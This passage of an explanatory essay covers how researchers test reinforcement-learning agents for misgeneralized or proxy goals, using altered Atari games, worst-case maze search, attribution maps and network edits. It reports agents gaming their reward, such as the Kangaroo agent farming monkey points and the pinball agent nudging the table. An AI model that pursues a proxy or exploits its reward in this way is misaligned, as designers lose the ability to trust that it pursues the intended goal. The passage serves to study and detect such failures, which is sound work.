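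Delfosse and colleagues describe the problem as previously unknown, but *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested it. In its version of Pong, agents did much better after training against an opponent that always tracked the ball than against one that tracked it only as it approached. The paper suggested that agents trained against the constant tracker used its paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position, and described these agents as unsuitable for playing against people.

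*Does DQN really learn?* (2022) suggests that Pong agents may also fail against a new opponent because they have perfected a shot towards the top or bottom of the screen that the built-in opponent can't return. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why agents miss the ball when the only change is that the usual opponent is invisible.

It is less clear whether these agents have a proxy goal. An agent might aim to stay level with the opponent, or it might aim to hit the ball and misjudge where the ball is, and it would move the same way in either case. A tester could at least rule out general confusion by stopping the opponent's paddle and measuring whether the agent's paddle stays level with it. The published scores don't include this measurement.

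### Why a lower score is not enough

An agent may score less in an altered game because it learned the wrong goal, because it no longer recognizes an object, or because the altered game is harder. One useful control is to train a new agent on the altered game. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) did this for several games, which they altered by overwriting values in memory as the games ran.

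| Game and alteration | Original agent, original game | Original agent, altered game | New agent trained on the altered game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Boxing: only one arm can punch | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

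In Pong, the new agent did at least as well as the original agent did in the original game. The altered game is therefore no harder to learn, and the original agent's low score must come from what it had learned. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, the new agents also scored zero. People found both altered games easier, but an agent that starts by moving at random may never reach a reward once the enemies are gone. The original agents may therefore have scored zero because they never learned a necessary skill, so their scores are not good evidence that they relied on a shortcut.

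In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but punching monkeys earns more points in total, so agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch. Removing the monkeys reveals that such an agent isn't trying to reach the joey. The fault is in the reward function, though, because the agent was doing what the score rewarded. An altered level can show that an agent's goal differs from the designer's, but the designer has to check the reward function to find out why.

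*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to more than 200 alterations of over 30 games. Most of the alterations were meant to make the games easier, so that a drop in score would be harder to attribute to difficulty. To check this, the researchers had more than 120 people each practise one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes and then play both the original and an altered version. People did better on the altered version in 13 of the games. IMPALA, which coped best overall of the six types of neural-network agent, lost more than half its performance in ten of the games.

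To compare games with different scoring, they calculated the change relative to a player that moves at random:

$$\text{change}=\frac{(M_{\text{altered}}-R_{\text{altered}})-(M_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}})}{\left|M_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}}\right|}$$

M is the agent's score and R is the random player's. A change of −1 means the agent does no better than random play in the altered game. A random player scores about −20.7 in ordinary Pong and −20.1 in the version where the opponent stands still. The Pong agent in the table therefore has a change of about −0.8, which means it lost most of its advantage over random play.

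The size of the drop also depended on the type of agent. When the opponent stood still in the 2025 tests, the scores of five of the six types fell sharply. DQN agents' average score, for example, fell from 19 to −15, while IMPALA agents' fell only from 9 to 6. All six types had trained with the same correlation between paddle and ball. Blüml and colleagues think IMPALA's training method probably explains its robustness, but they did not test this separately.

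Changes to an object's colour are harder to interpret. When the researchers turned the player red in Boxing, all six types of agent fell from scores of 77 or more to slightly below zero. The agents may have lost track of which boxer they controlled, so the drop is weak evidence about their goals. Delfosse and colleagues, who present the rewritten games in *JAXtari*, recommend reporting changes to appearance, dynamics and rewards separately, along with simplifications. Their games also make the retraining control much faster, since an agent that learns from the screen image can train for 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor.

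A tester interested in goals should also record where the agent goes, as the robot researchers did when they noted where a gripper first closed. Most of the Atari results include only scores.

### Searching for levels where an agent fails

A tester can alter only the features they think of, but a program can search for levels where the agent does badly. A simple search runs the agent in many levels, keeps the ones where it does worst, changes them slightly and repeats.

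In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues applied the idea to agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view. The agents performed at a human level on average, but the researchers optimized the structure of the mazes and found some, including surprisingly simple ones, in which the agents failed to find the goal. Agents with different networks failed in the same mazes, so mazes found using one agent can help test others. The agents may have failed because of something they shared, such as the distribution of training mazes.

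Like the regret-based methods, which run a similar search during training, such a search can find only levels that its edits can produce.

A search for low scores also finds clumsy agents as well as misdirected ones. To look for a particular proxy goal, the tester could search for levels θ with a high value of

$$D(\theta)=V_{\text{proxy}}(\pi;\theta)-V_{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

Here V_R is the reward that the agent π earns, and V_proxy is what it would earn if the reward function rewarded the proxy goal. An agent that is stuck earns neither reward, so D is zero. After the search finds a level, the tester should run the agent on it many more times, because a search through thousands of levels will turn up some where the agent was only unlucky.

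### What attribution maps leave out

Attribution maps highlight the parts of the picture that most influence a network's output. Delfosse and colleagues' maps for Pong agents highlighted both paddles and the ball, which gave the mistaken impression that the agents understood the game.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent moves its paddle to the height

$$y = 0.1\,b + 0.9\,e$$

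where b is the height of the ball and e that of the opponent's paddle. In ordinary play b and e are almost equal, so y is almost equal to b and the agent returns the ball. Both objects influence the output, so a map may well highlight both. But if the opponent stops at 60 while the ball arrives at 140, the agent moves to 68. Its paddle is only 16 pixels high, so it misses by a wide margin. The map correctly identifies what the agent uses, but not whether the ball alone would be enough.

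Saliency maps of similar agents can also look different. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) found that a strong Pong agent attended to little except its own paddle as the ball approached. After the agent hit a winning shot, the map centred on the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability and had overfitted to its opponent. This was reasonable, but the map did not show that the agent was using the opponent's paddle as a cue.

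Maps are more useful for suggesting what to test. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes a pinball agent that ignored the flippers and played by nudging the table. It steered the ball through one pipe exactly four times to collect a bonus, and the map then highlighted a different pipe. Anyone can check an explanation like this by watching the agent play or by removing the pipe.

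### Looking inside the network

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues combined attribution with edits to the network of a CoinRun agent. They found features in the network that responded to particular things in the game, such as kinds of obstacle. When they edited the network to make the agent blind to one kind of obstacle, it failed at that kind more often. Such an edit is stronger evidence than an attribution map because it tests how the feature affects the agent's behavior.

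"Understanding RL Vision" proposed the diversity hypothesis that features at a given level of abstraction become interpretable if and only if the training game levels are diverse enough at that level of abstraction. Agents trained on more game levels generalized better and had more interpretable features. This evidence is correlational and depends on people's judgement of what counts as interpretable. If the hypothesis is right, it applies to each kind of variation separately. CoinRun varies its obstacles, so agents should develop clear features for obstacles. But the coin is always at the end, so there is no similar reason to expect separate features for "coin" and "end of the level".

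Mini and colleagues also tried to steer the maze agent that sometimes ignored the cheese. After finding 11 channels that tracked the cheese's position, they changed a single number in one of these channels, out of 32,768 numbers in that layer. Setting the number at a given position to a high value often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze, as if there were cheese there.

To measure how well this worked, they calculated the probability of each move along the direct path to a square and took the geometric mean:

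$$\bar p=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

In 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 over all target squares when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. On a ten-step path, that difference would roughly double the mouse's chance of walking straight to the target. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner, and the mouse sometimes ignored the edited position just as it ignored distant cheese.

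In another experiment, the researchers recorded the layer's activity in a maze with and without the cheese and took the difference. Subtracting this difference from the layer's activity while the mouse was running made it much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They constructed a similar difference for the top right corner. Adding it made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, while subtracting it had no effect.

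A researcher who had only tried subtracting the corner signal might have wrongly concluded that the mouse wasn't drawn to the corner. If editing part of a network changes the agent's behaviour, that is good evidence that the part matters, but it may still matter if nothing changes, because a second mechanism may do the same job. Finding a signal for the cheese also doesn't show that the agent will go to it, since the channels tracked the cheese even in places where the mouse usually didn't go to it.

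### When the designer cannot widen the generator

When a test reveals a proxy goal, the obvious remedy is to vary the relevant feature and train again. If the designer can't do this, for instance because nobody can edit the simulator, the remaining methods all need information from outside the existing training environments.

An agent can sometimes get help from a person or another agent after deployment. Tu Trinh and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), comparing several rules for when an agent should ask for help. Asking consistently improved the agent's performance, but when the rule was based on its internal state, it tended to ask only after making a mistake. Its internal state didn't seem to represent the coin, so passing one in the middle of a level probably didn't register as unfamiliar.

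Another approach is to state the goal in words, which Giulio Starace proposed in 2023 as a way to address goal misgeneralization. The instruction "get the coin" distinguishes two goals that the training levels do not, provided the agent has learned what "coin" refers to. Agents can fail to learn this, as the robot arms did when they responded to an object's name by going to its usual place. The instruction therefore helps only if other training, perhaps on large and varied text and image data, has taught the agent to distinguish the object from its usual place.

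Armstrong and colleagues used new levels without any reward information. Their method for CoinRun works in four steps:

1. The agent trains on ordinary levels, where the coin is always at the end.
2. It explores 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, moving mostly to the right. It saves pictures from the first 50 time steps but receives no rewards.
3. An algorithm compares these pictures with the original training data and produces two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the end of the level and the other to getting the coin.
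4. A person looks at a high-scoring picture for each candidate and chooses the right one. The agent then practises in the new levels for 100,000 steps, using the chosen function as its reward.

The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't check exactly how it finds the candidates. DivDis, a published method for classifiers, shows one way it could work. It trains a model with several outputs that all have to fit the labelled data, and penalizes them for making related predictions on the unlabelled data. In CoinRun, "coin" and "end of the level" agree in every ordinary level but disagree once the coin has moved, so a similar penalty could lead one candidate to track the coin and another to track the end of the level.

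An ordinary agent got the coin in 59.1% of altered levels, compared with 71.7% for the agent retrained with the human choice. A "prudent" version that skipped the human choice and pursued the average of the two candidates got it in 65.4%. The retrained agent also had extra practice in the altered levels, and the researchers did not compare it with an agent that had the same practice while pursuing the wrong candidate, so some of the improvement might come from familiarity. But in a level where the ordinary agent kept jumping against the end wall, the retrained one turned back for the coin, which is hard to explain without a change of goal.

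This method needs pictures from levels where the two goals lead to different behavior, but nobody has to write a reward for those levels or know in advance that the coin's position matters. The pictures could come from deployment, but if the coin is at the end in all of those too, the algorithm can't distinguish the candidates.

### What a clean result supports

If an agent succeeds in all 300 levels drawn at random from a set of altered levels, the same calculation as for sampling a generator gives about 95% confidence that its failure rate in that set is below 1%. This doesn't extend to levels outside the set. For example, the robot model that reliably found objects only when they had moved less than 20 centimetres would have passed any number of tests at short distances.

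Passing the test is also evidence against only the proxy goals that the altered levels could expose. Moving the coin in CoinRun tests for "run to the end" but not for "go to yellow things". Testing for the second goal requires a yellow decoy. The result applies only to the agent tested, because the random seed can affect which goal an agent learns.

A careful tester would therefore report, for example, that in 300 levels with the coin at least ten squares from the end wall, the agent collected it every time, while a script that ran to the right never did. This would rule out running to the right as a full description of the agent's goal in such levels.
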